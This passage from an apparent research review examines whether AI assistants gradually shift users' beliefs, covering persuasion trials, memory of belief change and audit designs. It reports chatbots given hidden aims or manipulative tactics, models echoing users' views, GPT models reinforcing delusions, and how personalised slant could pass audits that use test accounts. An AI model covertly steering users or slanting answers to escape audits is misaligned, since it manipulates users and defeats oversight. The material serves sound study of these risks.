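But multiplying by ten million also multiplies the uncertainty. On a yes-or-no question, a simple comparison between groups of 1,050 has a margin of error of about four percentage points. For ten million users, a one-point estimate could therefore mean that 500,000 people moved in the direction the chatbot pushed, or that 300,000 moved the other way. Making better use of people's earlier answers would narrow this range, but the 100,000 figure would still be a best guess from an experiment that may have found no effect.

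Changing individuals' views also doesn't necessarily change the average. Kalla's chatbot argued against each person's view, so it pushed supporters of the policy one way and opponents the other. In an evenly divided population, those shifts would cancel out. A sponsor would want to move everyone in the same direction, but the half who already agreed would move less. If they didn't move at all and the other half moved by one point, the average shift would be half a point.

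An unintended slant may have even less effect. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* compares models told to argue for a side with models answering as usual. The models told to argue were much more persuasive. The others had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest shift that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. That finding concerns conversations rather than months of use, but it gives a reason not to assume that an assistant with a measurable slant necessarily shifts its users' views.

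### Repeated contact and growing trust

If trust grows with use, as in the scenario from *Risks from AI persuasion*, later conversations could be more persuasive than earlier ones. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), bears on whether repeated use brings people closer to an AI. In the trial, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The 4,960 conversations included subjects such as setting boundaries and repairing a strained friendship or marriage.

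The researchers varied the information the chatbot had about each person. They gave it nothing from earlier sessions for one group, summaries of the person's previous conversations for another, and a profile drawn from a long survey for a third. They measured how close people felt to the AI, how much they relied on it, how much they disclosed, and how willing they were to seek its advice. They did not measure political beliefs or try to change them.

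How competent and useful people found the AI, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. People with a personalised chatbot did, however, share information and seek advice differently. Akbulut and colleagues also found that taking advice from the AI could affect how willing people said they were to take advice from other people. This matters if friends and relatives would otherwise supply the missing side of an argument.

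Random assignment supports the trial's conclusions about personalisation, but everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so there is no comparison group for the changes that came with repeated use. Some of those changes might come from growing used to the study and its daily questionnaires. Even if people do feel closer to an assistant after five days, that doesn't establish that its slant shifts their views more.

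*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), an Italian dataset, is closer to the tenant's routine of returning to one subject. Each of 770 adults had one conversation a week for four weeks, always with the same model and on the same topic, either climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek-chat V3 and Mistral Large. After each session, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the conversation had changed their opinion and how well their initial arguments had held up. They also rated how human the AI seemed and said how they would divide a hypothetical €100 between themselves and a charity. Before each session, they answered questions about their trust in language models.

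This dataset covers changes in belief, but only through people's own reports. People may report a change after a good discussion when they hold the same view as a month ago, or report no change when their view has drifted. The models also didn't argue for a fixed position. Hidden instructions told them to point out fallacies in the user's first message and stay on the subject, while on-screen prompts encouraged the user to challenge them. There was no comparison group without AI conversations, and only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered are in the final data. Researchers can use the dataset to study whether reported change rises or falls from week to week, but not to establish how much of that change the conversations caused.

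Zhao and colleagues studied repeated use by randomly assigning ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely, and the difference remained two weeks after they had started using AI again. The study measured loneliness and social contact but not belief. Its design would still suit the question about slant well, because it starts with people who have already used AI in their own lives for months. If an assistant had been sustaining a change in someone's opinion, that opinion should begin to drift back once the person stopped using it.

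### Bias that builds up over hundreds of judgements

The clearest demonstration that small shifts add up concerns perception. In the main experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw sets of twelve faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition system trained on these answers classified 65% of new sets as "more sad".

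A new group of people then worked with that system. They first made 150 judgements alone and chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time, so they began with almost no bias. On each of the next 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could change their own. They switched on about a third of the trials where the AI disagreed. Their initial answers to new faces, given before they saw the AI's answer, also drifted from 50.7% "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last.

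The AI exaggerated the original bias because human answers to such a hard task were inconsistent. With little else to learn from, it could improve its predictions by leaning towards the more common answer. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with a 3% tilt, it reproduced that tilt, but when they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, it called every set more sad. People who worked with other people's answers instead of the AI's did not become more biased over time, and people who worked with an accurate AI got better at the task.

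The experiments show that small, consistent errors can add up and that people carry the resulting bias over to new cases. They covered perceptual, emotional and social judgements, with 1,401 participants in total. But the conditions were close to ideal for learning a bias. The faces vanished before anyone could examine them, participants had no opinion to defend, and they saw hundreds of the AI's answers in quick succession. The tenant has days between conversations to read a newspaper, talk to neighbours or forget what the assistant told her. Applying the face experiment to her requires assuming that political opinions form in the same way as snap impressions, only more slowly.

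### Assistants whose stated views also move

The calculations above assume that the assistant pushes the same way every time. But what a language model says about an issue can change as a conversation gets longer, because the model generates each reply from all the preceding text, including the user's own words.

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) measured changes in both participants' opinions and chatbots' stated positions. They assigned each of 266 participants one of 50 controversial topics and either a written statement to read, a debate with a standard chatbot or a debate with a chatbot that had personal information about them. The participants' opinions barely changed, while the chatbots' positions moved much more, towards those of the people they were debating. Personalisation increased the movement on both sides. Personal stories seem to have done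 the same, since a change was most likely in exchanges where participants described something from their own lives.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied models rather than people. They asked models for their position on a question, had them debate or read at length, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated position had shifted in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet's in 24.9%. Shifts also occurred without debate. Grok 4's stated position shifted in 27.2% of cases on political questions after it read texts from the opposing side. When the models looked for material themselves, the figures were lower, between 1.7% for GPT-5 and 10.8% for Grok 4.

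The models generally shifted more as they read further into two conservative texts, up to 80,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), but with two progressive texts most of the shift came early. Geng and colleagues chose safety questions on which the models already disagreed, which may have made those answers easier to change. Newer models have since replaced all the ones they tested.

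If assistants tend to drift towards their users' views, a sponsor's slant may weaken in a long conversation with someone who pushes back, but persist with someone who doesn't. The drift would also make gradual influence look more like flattery, because each user's assistant would lean a different way. It would also be harder to tell who influenced whom. If the tenant's assistant has a year of her questions in its memory, some of its slant by December may have come from her. Comparing her opinions in January and December could not separate her effect on the assistant from its effect on her.

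## Why people miss changes in their own beliefs

To compare her opinions in January and December, the tenant has to know what she thought in January. Unless she wrote it down, she has to rely on memory, and people partly rebuild their memories of past beliefs from what they believe now. When a belief changes, the memory of the old belief tends to shift toward the new one, so the change looks smaller than it was. This is the best support for the first half of the third premise, that the person does not see the change.

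### Remembering an earlier belief about spanking

Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, asked American psychology students early in a semester whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. The students answered from 1 (completely disbelieve) to 9 (completely believe), in an online survey that also covered unrelated subjects. Six to eleven weeks later, some of those who had taken a clear side (1 to 3 or 7 to 9) read a text of about 1,900 words that presented only research supporting one side. Wolfe and Williams chose the side at random, so some students read a case for the view they already held and others read a case against it.

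The students then took comprehension tests and rated their belief again. An experimenter collected the ratings and handed out a second sheet, where students had to circle the answer they had given at the start of the semester. In the table, 1 is the strongest belief in a student's original view, 5 is unsure and 9 is the strongest belief in the opposite view.

| Experiment | Text argued | At screening | After reading | Screening answer as recalled |
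|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (128 students) | Against their view | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| First | For their view | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Second (117 students) | Against their view | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Second | For their view | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In both experiments, students who read the case against their view changed their beliefs by nearly 1.8 points, but they remembered starting about 1.3 points closer to their new view than they had. Going by memory, they would have noticed only a quarter of the change. Some of the change probably had nothing to do with the text, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. Students who read a text they agreed with also drifted a little. After subtracting that drift, the opposing text moved beliefs by about 1.4 points and memories of earlier beliefs by about 0.9, roughly two-thirds as far.

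The students whose beliefs changed most also made the largest recall errors. Wolfe and Williams found no sign that the text affected memory except by changing the belief. They calculated both belief change and recall error by subtracting from the same screening answer, so a careless screening answer would inflate both, and their analysis may exaggerate the link between them. The comparison between the two randomly assigned texts does not have this problem.

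Students who understood the text better did not recall their earlier beliefs significantly better, whether understanding was measured by how many of its sentences they recognised or by how much of its evidence they could list.

Wolfe and Williams offer two explanations, which could both be true. One is that a current belief comes to mind easily and influences how people recall an older one. The other, which the psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989, is that people assume their beliefs are stable and work backwards from the present. That assumption is often right, but people who rely on it will miss the times their beliefs did change. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) cites a large study in which party affiliation stayed the same over almost four decades and only a minority of individual attitudes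 fluctuated.

Some students may also have had little prior opinion about spanking to remember. Wolfe and Williams chose the topic partly because few of the students had children or knew the research, so some may have made up an opinion when the survey asked for one. Jarrett (2017), in *We're surprisingly unaware of when our own beliefs change*, cautions that the results would probably be different for deeply held beliefs.

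### Elections, conspiracy theories and the pandemic

Bem and McConnell (1970) had found the same error much earlier. In their experiment, people had to argue for a position they disagreed with, which changed their attitudes. They then recalled original attitudes that closely matched their new ones. Critics suggested that the order of the questions had encouraged matching answers. The spanking experiments are open to the same criticism, because the students always gave their current belief first. However, Wolfe, Williams and three colleagues varied the order in a separate study and found that it made no difference.

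Wolfe and Williams also describe a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman that was closer to a conversation. High school students joined others who shared their view to discuss bussing, the policy of sending children to schools outside their neighbourhood to achieve racial integration. One member of each group, working for the researchers, argued strongly for the other side. The students tended to move towards that person's position, and they remembered their original attitudes as closer to their new ones than to what they had actually said.

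The error also occurs outside the laboratory. *From Primary to Presidency* followed 602 Americans through the 2016 presidential election. In May, Democrats who had wanted a nominee other than Hillary Clinton rated her at 42 out of 100 on average. Just before the November election, they rated her at 51 and remembered rating her at 47 in May. Across four candidates, people's current opinions predicted what they remembered thinking better than their actual earlier opinions did. After the election, the researchers explained this bias and asked people whether it might have affected them. Only 24% said it might have, and some of those who denied it had changed their rating of a candidate by more than 30 points.

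People seem better at judging how much others will change than how much they have changed themselves. Douglas and Sutton (2008), in *The hidden impact of conspiracy theories*, gave half of 96 British students a list of reasons to think that Princess Diana's death was not an accident. On a seven-point scale, those students agreed with conspiracy theories about her death 0.93 points more than the students who had read nothing, but they reported moving only 0.15 points. They guessed that the same list would move their classmates by 0.71 points.

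Trying harder to remember an earlier belief helps a little. Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues (2023), in *Historical narratives about the COVID-19 pandemic are motivationally biased*, asked 1,644 Germans in late 2022 to recall survey answers they had given in summer 2020 or the following winter. Their recalled estimates of infection risk followed their current views and had no clear relation to their original estimates. In a second study, with 3,105 people, neither an explanation of the bias nor a €100 raffle that favoured accurate answers significantly improved recall. In a third, the chance of a €25 bonus reduced the error on some questions but did not eliminate it.

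People therefore keep some trace of an earlier belief and can recover part of it if they have enough reason to try. The tenant has no such reason, but she may also have less motive to misremember, since the errors in the pandemic studies were larger among people who identified strongly with their choice to get vaccinated or to refuse.

### Fifteen steps of one point

Suppose a man rates his support for a road toll at 40 out of 100, and some time later at 55. If one documentary caused the whole change, and his memory of his old view shifted two-thirds as far as his belief, he would remember having started at 50. His view would seem to him to have changed by five points, which he might well notice.

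Now suppose he moves in fifteen steps of one point, and at each step compares his view only with the last position he remembers. After the first step, he no longer compares it with his starting point of 40. The largest difference he sees is one point, or a third of a point if his memory shifts as before. The moving baseline matters more here than the faulty memory, because even someone who recalled last week's opinion perfectly would see a change of only one point.

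This is an inference from the memory studies, which tested single changes rather than long series of them. It might not hold if the man has a fixed point of comparison, such as a petition he signed against the toll or an argument with his sister. He may also notice the change when he passes 50 and starts to support something he used to oppose. Perhaps for this reason, the tenant noticed that she had changed her mind about rent control, though she couldn't tell from that how much her assistant's choice of facts had contributed.

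People may also remember which way something changed while misremembering how high or low it was. *Productivity and stress recollection inaccuracy*, a study of people working from home, found signs of this in how they remembered their productivity. If people remember their beliefs the same way, each of the fifteen steps in one direction would give the man another chance to notice the trend.

### Asking people whether they changed

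People sometimes acknowledge that a conversation influenced them. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 44% of participants said that talking with a language model for about ten minutes had changed their views on American political issues, and almost the same share said so about AI policy. However, the model discussed the issues with them openly and the researchers asked immediately afterward, so participants did not have to remember a view from months before.

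Direct questions of this kind can also exaggerate change. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) found that people who are asked how something changed their attitude often report the attitude itself. For example, someone who would never have voted for a politician may say that a scandal made her less likely to do so. The exaggeration shrank substantially when people could state their present opinion first. Graham and Coppock recommend asking people what they think now and what they would think if they had never heard the news. This method gets the direction of the effect wrong much less often.

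That method works for a scandal because people can imagine not having heard about it. To use it, the tenant would have to imagine a year of answers that stressed different facts, including some she has never seen.

### Whether unawareness makes influence illegitimate

A sceptic could accept all this evidence and deny that it counts against AI, arguing that an influence can be legitimate even when people don't notice it, as in much of education. The students in the spanking experiments misremembered their earlier beliefs after reading summaries of research, which is an ordinary way to learn. People also pick up opinions from books and friends without keeping track of the change, and they often forget the reasons too. The political scientist Lodge (1995) cites an experiment in which a change of opinion lasted over six weeks regardless of how well people remembered the arguments behind it.

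The sceptic is right that people's failure to notice a change in their beliefs doesn't show whether the material was sound. People underestimated how much their views had changed both after reading research and after reading rumours about Diana. Their failure to notice doesn't show that they were influenced covertly either, because even an honest textbook can leave readers unsure of what they used to think. Influence is covert when the influencer hides something, and a hidden advertisement can work even on someone who remembers their earlier views perfectly. Whether the assistant treats the tenant fairly depends on what it leaves out and why.

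Because people can be unaware that their beliefs have changed, users' own reports cannot serve as the check on an assistant's influence. If a developer surveyed its users and few felt influenced, that would be weak evidence that its assistant had no effect. A critic who found that many felt influenced might be overestimating the effect, because direct questions can exaggerate change. People can also have poor reasons for feeling uninfluenced. One writer whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed reasoned that the assistant had no influence because the writer had rejected some of its suggestions.

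Some safeguards against the influence of books and friends work even when people do not notice their own beliefs changing. Critics can read the same book, and friends disagree with one another. The sceptic's comparison of AI assistants to books and friends is therefore most reassuring where an assistant's users have similar safeguards.

### What a written record would fix

If the tenant had written down her opinion in January, she would not need to remember it. *Factors influencing specialty choice and the effect of recall bias* gives an idea of how often such records reveal errors of memory. Irish medical students named the specialty they wanted to enter, and later, as interns, said whether their choice had changed. Of the 121 who said it had not, 22 had named a different specialty the first time. Of the 49 who said it had, 13 had named the same specialty both times, though a few of these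 may have changed their minds and then changed back. About a fifth of the answers therefore conflicted with the records, even though a medical career matters more than most survey questions.

One earlier rating would still be an unreliable baseline. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) describe the political scientist Philip Converse's finding that people's answers to some survey questions varied almost randomly over time. If the tenant wrote down 47 in January and 53 in December, the difference might be random. Several ratings at each end of the year would help separate a real shift from random variation.

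She would also have to record her opinions on the right subjects before she had any reason to suspect a slant, and a general slant might affect subjects she never thought to list. That record would not preserve what the assistant told her, and memory of that is unreliable too. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 29.5% of the 509 people in a comparison group remembered a label identifying the chatbot as AI, although nobody had shown them one.

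Even a perfect record would show only that her opinion had changed. Her rent might have gone up during the year, or she might have read a good book about housing. To find out whether the assistant caused the change, researchers would have to compare many people like her who used differently slanted assistants. Outside auditors could test the assistant for slant without relying on her memory.

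## Why auditing single answers misses gradual influence

Auditors who want to know whether the tenant's assistant influenced her can measure the content of its answers, the change in its users' opinions, and how much of that change the assistant caused. They only need enough answers to measure the content, but they have to survey users at least twice to measure the change, and they also need a comparison group to measure how much of it the assistant caused.

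Suppose average support for rent control among the assistant's users falls from 52 to 47 over a year. The assistant may have caused the drop, but so may a newspaper series about abandoned building sites. If support in a randomly assigned comparison group fell from 52 to 48, the assistant accounts for one of the five points. A comparison group can also reveal influence when users' opinions stay the same. If users' support stayed at 52 while the comparison group's rose to 55 after a wave of evictions, the assistant kept its users' support three points lower than it would otherwise have been.

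### How many answers it takes to find a slant

Anyone can expose an invented quotation in a single answer by looking up the speech and finding that the words are missing. A single answer isn't enough to show whether an assistant is slanted, because slant is a tendency across many answers. An answer that leans against rent control may come from an even-handed assistant, and an assistant that usually leans against it will sometimes give an answer in favour.

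Suppose auditors record which side each answer favours. One system favours the landlords' side in 50% of its answers and another in 52%. In a hundred answers from each, the expected counts are 50 and 52, but chance alone typically shifts each count by about five. The number of answers needed from each system is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares. The figure 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. With shares of 0.52 and 0.50, the result is about 9,800 answers from each system. If the slanted system favoured one side in 60% of its answers, about 385 from each would do.

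Grading errors increase the number of answers auditors need. If graders randomly put 10% of answers on the wrong side, the two-point gap looks like 1.6 points, and the auditors need about 15,300 answers from each system. They also need a variety of questions, because asking one question 9,800 times measures the slant on that question precisely but reveals little about the slant on others.

Auditors who don't know which subjects might be slanted have to test many of them. If they test 100 with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, they should expect about five false alarms even when nothing is slanted. Cutting the risk to 0.05% per subject largely prevents these false alarms, but raises the number of answers needed to about 23,000 per system on every subject.

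Auditors could instead test one system against a fixed standard of 50%, which takes about half as many answers. But they would first have to decide that 50% is the right standard. Where the evidence strongly supports one side, an accurate assistant will favour that side most of the time. Comparing two systems avoids this decision, but it shows only that the systems differ, and either could be the slanted one.

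Software can collect and grade thousands of answers cheaply, so an outside checker can find even a mild slant in a public chatbot that gives everyone much the same answers. That part of the third premise is false. Tests by Forum AI and the *Washington Post* have found political leanings in several chatbots.

### How many people it takes to find an effect

Finding an effect on people is more expensive. Let *d* be the true effect in standard deviations (SD) and *n* the number of people in each group. Chance differences between the two group averages have a typical size of √(2/*n*). To meet the same standards of 5% and 80%, the true effect must be 2.8 times that size, so

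*n* = 2 × 2.8² / *d*², or about 16/*d*².

In Kalla's field experiment, one open conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 SD, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted them by 0.034 SD. Detecting the larger effect takes about 120 people per group, and the smaller one takes about 13,600. With groups of about 1,050, roughly the size of Kalla's, a simple comparison would have about a 12% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 SD.

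Rare exposure raises the required sample size in the same way. If only one user in ten has a conversation that shifts people by 0.36 SD, the number of people needed in each group rises from about 120 to about 12,000. Auditors can avoid this by recruiting people who already ask about the subject, such as tenants, but the results will then apply only to similar people.

Measuring attitudes beforehand lowers all these figures. Most of the variation in people's opinions in December was already there in January, and auditors can subtract the part that January's answers predict. If the correlation between the two sets of answers is *r*, the number of people needed falls to (1 − *r*²) times the original number. The 13,600 falls to about 4,900 with a correlation of 0.8, and to about 2,600 with 0.9.

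The reduction in sample size is smaller when answers are unstable. With a correlation of 0.5, auditors still need about 10,200 people per group. This problem is worst in long studies, because opinions have more time to change for unrelated reasons. Averaging answers to several questions about the same policy gives a steadier measure than asking one. To catch the effects of flattery, auditors should also analyze supporters and opponents separately, which requires the full number of people on each side.

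### What transcripts reveal about belief change

Large surveys are expensive, so auditors might prefer to scan conversations for manipulative language and treat a high score as a sign that users were influenced. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested this shortcut in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. Their dataset, PUPPET, contains conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in the United States and Britain.

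Each participant chose an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even when the risk is high. Participants then talked with the model for five to ten turns and rated the statement again. The researchers randomly varied the model's hidden instructions so that it had no hidden aim, an aim that served the user, or an aim that served the system's owner. They also varied whether the model had a profile of the participant.

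The researchers then applied four existing methods of detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to every transcript, producing nine scores. They compared each score with how far the person's belief had moved in either direction. Eight of the nine correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04, too close to zero to distinguish from chance. The exception was a rating of how persuasive the conversation was overall, which had a correlation of 0.137 and accounted for about 2% of the variation in belief change.

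Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict the change directly. Four models received each transcript and the person's starting rating, and predicted the final rating. Their predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. Personal details such as age, personality and values did not consistently improve the predictions.

Even these predictions would be little help in judging a single conversation. Their typical error, weighted toward large misses, was 20 to 22 points. The real changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so guessing the average change every time would have been about as accurate as the worst of the four models.

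The detectors did poorly partly because people's ratings vary at random, and no transcript could predict that part of the change. But noise can't fully explain the result, because the models' predictions were subject to the same noise and still did much better. Shen and colleagues point out that the detectors are meant to recognise manipulative language, which is a different task from estimating its effect.

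The predictions also tended to be better when the influence was easier to recognise. For GPT-4o, the correlation reached 0.54 when the persuading model had a personal profile and an aim that could harm the user. With a profile and a benign aim, the four models' correlations were only 0.18 to 0.34. A mild slant using true statements would presumably be even harder to recognise from a transcript, but PUPPET did not test one. It also covered only single conversations, with the second rating immediately afterwards.

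*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from Google DeepMind, also found that manipulative language is a poor predictor of influence. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants learned about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, either by talking with the model or by turning over information cards. The cards also favoured one side, so the comparison measured the effect of conversation beyond that of slanted text.

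One version of the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. Another had a hidden goal but no instructions to use those tactics. In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained at least one tactic, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Both versions changed beliefs more than the cards did, and their effects did not differ significantly from each other. An auditor who counted tactics would still have rated the first version more than three times as manipulative as the second.

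In some other cases, the instruction to manipulate did make the model more effective. The model got better at strengthening people's existing beliefs about investments and at reversing their preferences between supplements. Appeals to fear and guilt may have backfired, since they were associated with less belief change, but this is only a correlation because the researchers did not assign individual tactics at random.

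Akbulut and colleagues regard manipulation as a harm in itself, whether or not it works, so counting tactics is still useful. But their eight tactics include things like guilt, false promises and false urgency, not selective emphasis, so the tenant's assistant could score zero on every item.

### Effects that appear only across sessions

Some warning signs depend on timing. *Long-term Measurements*, a position paper published in August 2026 by Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. Ten mentions in one conversation may just mean the user is exploring the subject, while one mention a week for ten weeks may point to a more serious problem. The amount of text could be the same either way, and a reviewer who read only one of the weekly sessions would find a single remark.

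The paper sorts the long-term effects of chatbots into four groups.

| Group | Effects | Why one session is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Social and emotional | Attachment to the AI; dependence that displaces human contact | Bonds grow as the AI draws on past conversations, and social habits change slowly |
| Cognitive | Loss of skills; misplaced trust | Skills fade through lack of practice, and trust drifts as use becomes habitual |
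| Beliefs and values | Reinforced delusions; convergence of political or moral views; persuasion spread over many sessions; changes in goals and values | Each step may be small or look harmless |
| Clinical | Mental-health problems; compulsive use | Escalation is visible only in a sequence of sessions |

Persuasion over many sessions is close to the gradual shift described in this comparison. The only evidence the paper cites for it is a study by Akbulut and colleagues in which each person had one conversation. For the convergence of views, the paper cites the autocomplete experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, among others, but those experiments measured the effect of one writing task. The table is a useful list of what to measure, but it doesn't establish that small persuasive effects build up.

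Mitchell and colleagues want researchers to treat a chatbot as an intervention and measure its effects on people with established psychological scales. They also suggest estimating some of these outcomes from users' messages to avoid repeated questionnaires. They warn that such estimates can be badly biased, and that someone who never mentions a feeling may still have it. The same would be true of opinions, since the tenant might ask fifty questions about rent control without ever saying whether she supports it.

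### Private conversations and personalised answers

Auditors usually can't observe the answers that other people receive, so they ask questions from a test account. This works well if everyone gets similar answers. In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, another position paper from August 2026, Cha (2026) argues that personalisation undermines this assumption. An assistant that adapts to each user's history and preferences can behave in many different ways, and a test account with no history shows only one of them.

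Suppose 60% of an assistant's answers to landlords favour landlords, and 60% of its answers to tenants favour tenants. Auditors using a new account with no history might get an even split, and the assistant would pass the audit while slanting its answers to every landlord and tenant who used it. Auditors could build accounts with different histories, but they would have to guess which histories matter and collect several hundred or several thousand answers for each one.

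Cha also objects that audits treat harm as fixed and as the same for everyone in a demographic group. In one of her examples, a user at first enjoys recommendations for food from her own culture but later finds them reductive. Cha proposes letting users mark a harmful answer during the conversation, explain the problem if they want to, and consult descriptions that other people have written. She recognises that this could put the most work on people whom the default answers serve worst, and that they might have to disclose more about themselves to get better answers.

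Cha's proposal covers only harms that users notice and feel bad about. People often miss changes in their own beliefs, and the tenant was content with her assistant, so she would have had nothing to report. Cha's criticism of test accounts without a history applies more directly to gradual persuasion than her proposal does.

### The interface auditors test and the product people use

Most automated audits reach a model through its programming interface (API), which lets software send thousands of questions. The public uses an app or website, where the company may add hidden instructions, filters and memory. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through the API and half through the ChatGPT website. OpenAI described the API versions in its documentation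 as suitable for evaluating the models on the website.

The conversations concerned conspiracy theories, delusions and pseudoscience. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user, and research assistants copied its messages into the website by hand. They then graded each reply for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behaviour, such as pushing back.

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 was somewhat worse on the website, though the gap was smaller. An auditor who used only the API would have overestimated harmful behaviour on the website for GPT-4o and underestimated it for GPT-5, so no simple correction would fix the results.

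The behaviour behind one API address also changed over time. In tests from August 2025, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same address with the same opening prompts in October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful by a similar margin. A slant that an audit measures in January may therefore be gone by June, and the tenant who used one assistant for a year may have been talking to several models, each for several months.

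The study was small, with 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and the two human graders agreed only moderately. It did not measure political slant. It also used temporary chats, so it could not test the effect of memory, which may be the most important difference between the API and the product for someone who returns every week.

The amount of manual work is an obstacle. The research assistants collected 280 replies for each combination. Even if every reply were independent, comparing two sets of 280 could reliably distinguish a balanced system from a slanted one only if the gap was at least about 12 percentage points. Finding a two-point gap on the website would take 35 times as many replies.

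### Audit designs that could work

In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, an undated talk about research at the UK AI Security Institute, Anna Gausen lists five ways to study influence, from least to most demanding: checking whether a model refuses to manipulate, running automated conversations with simulated users, having experts try to provoke bad behaviour, monitoring real use, and running randomised trials with people. She says the first two are the most common and tend to measure only the model's side of the exchange. The effect of an argument also depends on who reads it, what they already thought and how long they have used the system.

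Four designs look most useful for gradual influence.

| Design | What it can reveal | What it misses | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | Slant in answers to users with different histories | Any effect on real people | Almost none |
| Donated chat logs | Answers that real users received over months or years | What those users would otherwise have believed | High, even without names |
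| User panels | Changes in opinion alongside ordinary use | The cause, when people choose their own assistants | High, especially if software logs their activity |
| Randomised groups run by a developer | The effect of a difference between two versions | Any influence that both versions share | Depends on whether the developer links opinions to chats |

**Simulated users** are the only practical way to run a year of weekly conversations in an afternoon. Auditors could give one simulated person a landlord's history and another a tenant's, ask both assistants the same questions, and look for a growing difference between their answers. The main weakness is a lack of realism. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in conversations with simulated participants than in conversations with real ones. In one test by Kirgis and colleagues, the simulated user reported calling a crisis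 line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital while continuing to chat. Mitchell and colleagues add that simulations become less realistic over long periods and can turn demographic details into stereotypes.

**Donated chat logs** show what an assistant told real people, including any effect its memory had on the answers. For *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), 52 people put their ChatGPT or Claude histories into a tool that analysed how their use had changed. The paper concludes that people increasingly hand over beliefs, judgements and decisions to AI. But the researchers recruited regular users who already consulted chatbots on personal or subjective matters, so the result may not apply to other users. Logs also can't show what the donors would have believed without the assistant.

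Removing names does not make the logs strongly anonymous, since a year of questions about rent, health and family can identify someone or expose things they never meant to share. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) examines what AI systems can infer about people from ChatGPT histories after identifying details are removed. It leaves predictions of Indian participants' caste to a separate study with more safeguards because they are so sensitive. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used paid donations of ChatGPT and Gemini histories, which a third-party company collected and only authorised researchers could open.

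A developer can analyse far more conversations than volunteers will donate. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic used to summarise a million Claude conversations without people reading the raw text. A developer could use such a system to search for a slant in real answers, but outsiders would have to trust the company's choice of what to look for.

**User panels** follow the same people over time. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people installed a browser extension for two weeks. It asked them to reflect right after certain AI conversations and again when a related email arrived. It also asked permission to collect their browsing activity in between. A similar panel could record whether the tenant repeated her assistant's arguments in a letter to her landlord, but it would need access to her chats, email and browsing. Frequent questions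 about rent control might also make her think harder about the assistant's answers than usual. Participants also drop out, and those who remain may be unusual.

A panel without random assignment has a further problem, because people choose their own assistants. If Grok users move to the right over a year and ChatGPT users do not, Grok may have caused the difference, or people who were already moving right may have preferred Grok. Earlier surveys can reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

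Comparing randomised groups over time can reveal gradual influence that audits of single answers miss. Gausen describes a trial in which 3,500 people spent a month using AI systems that differed in how strongly they sought a personal relationship with users. Participants came to want more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less, and emotional conversations lifted their mood at first but brought no lasting benefit. A survey after one conversation would have recorded the initial lift in mood, but not how these effects changed over the month.

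A developer could do something similar for slant in its own product. It would survey users' opinions on several policies, give a randomly chosen half of the users a version with more balanced answers, and survey everyone again six months later. Detecting an effect of 0.034 SD would take about 27,200 people in total without adjusting for earlier opinions. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI's chief executive reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, so the trial would need about one user in 30,000. If only 5% of those invited completed both surveys, the company would have to invite about 540,000 people.

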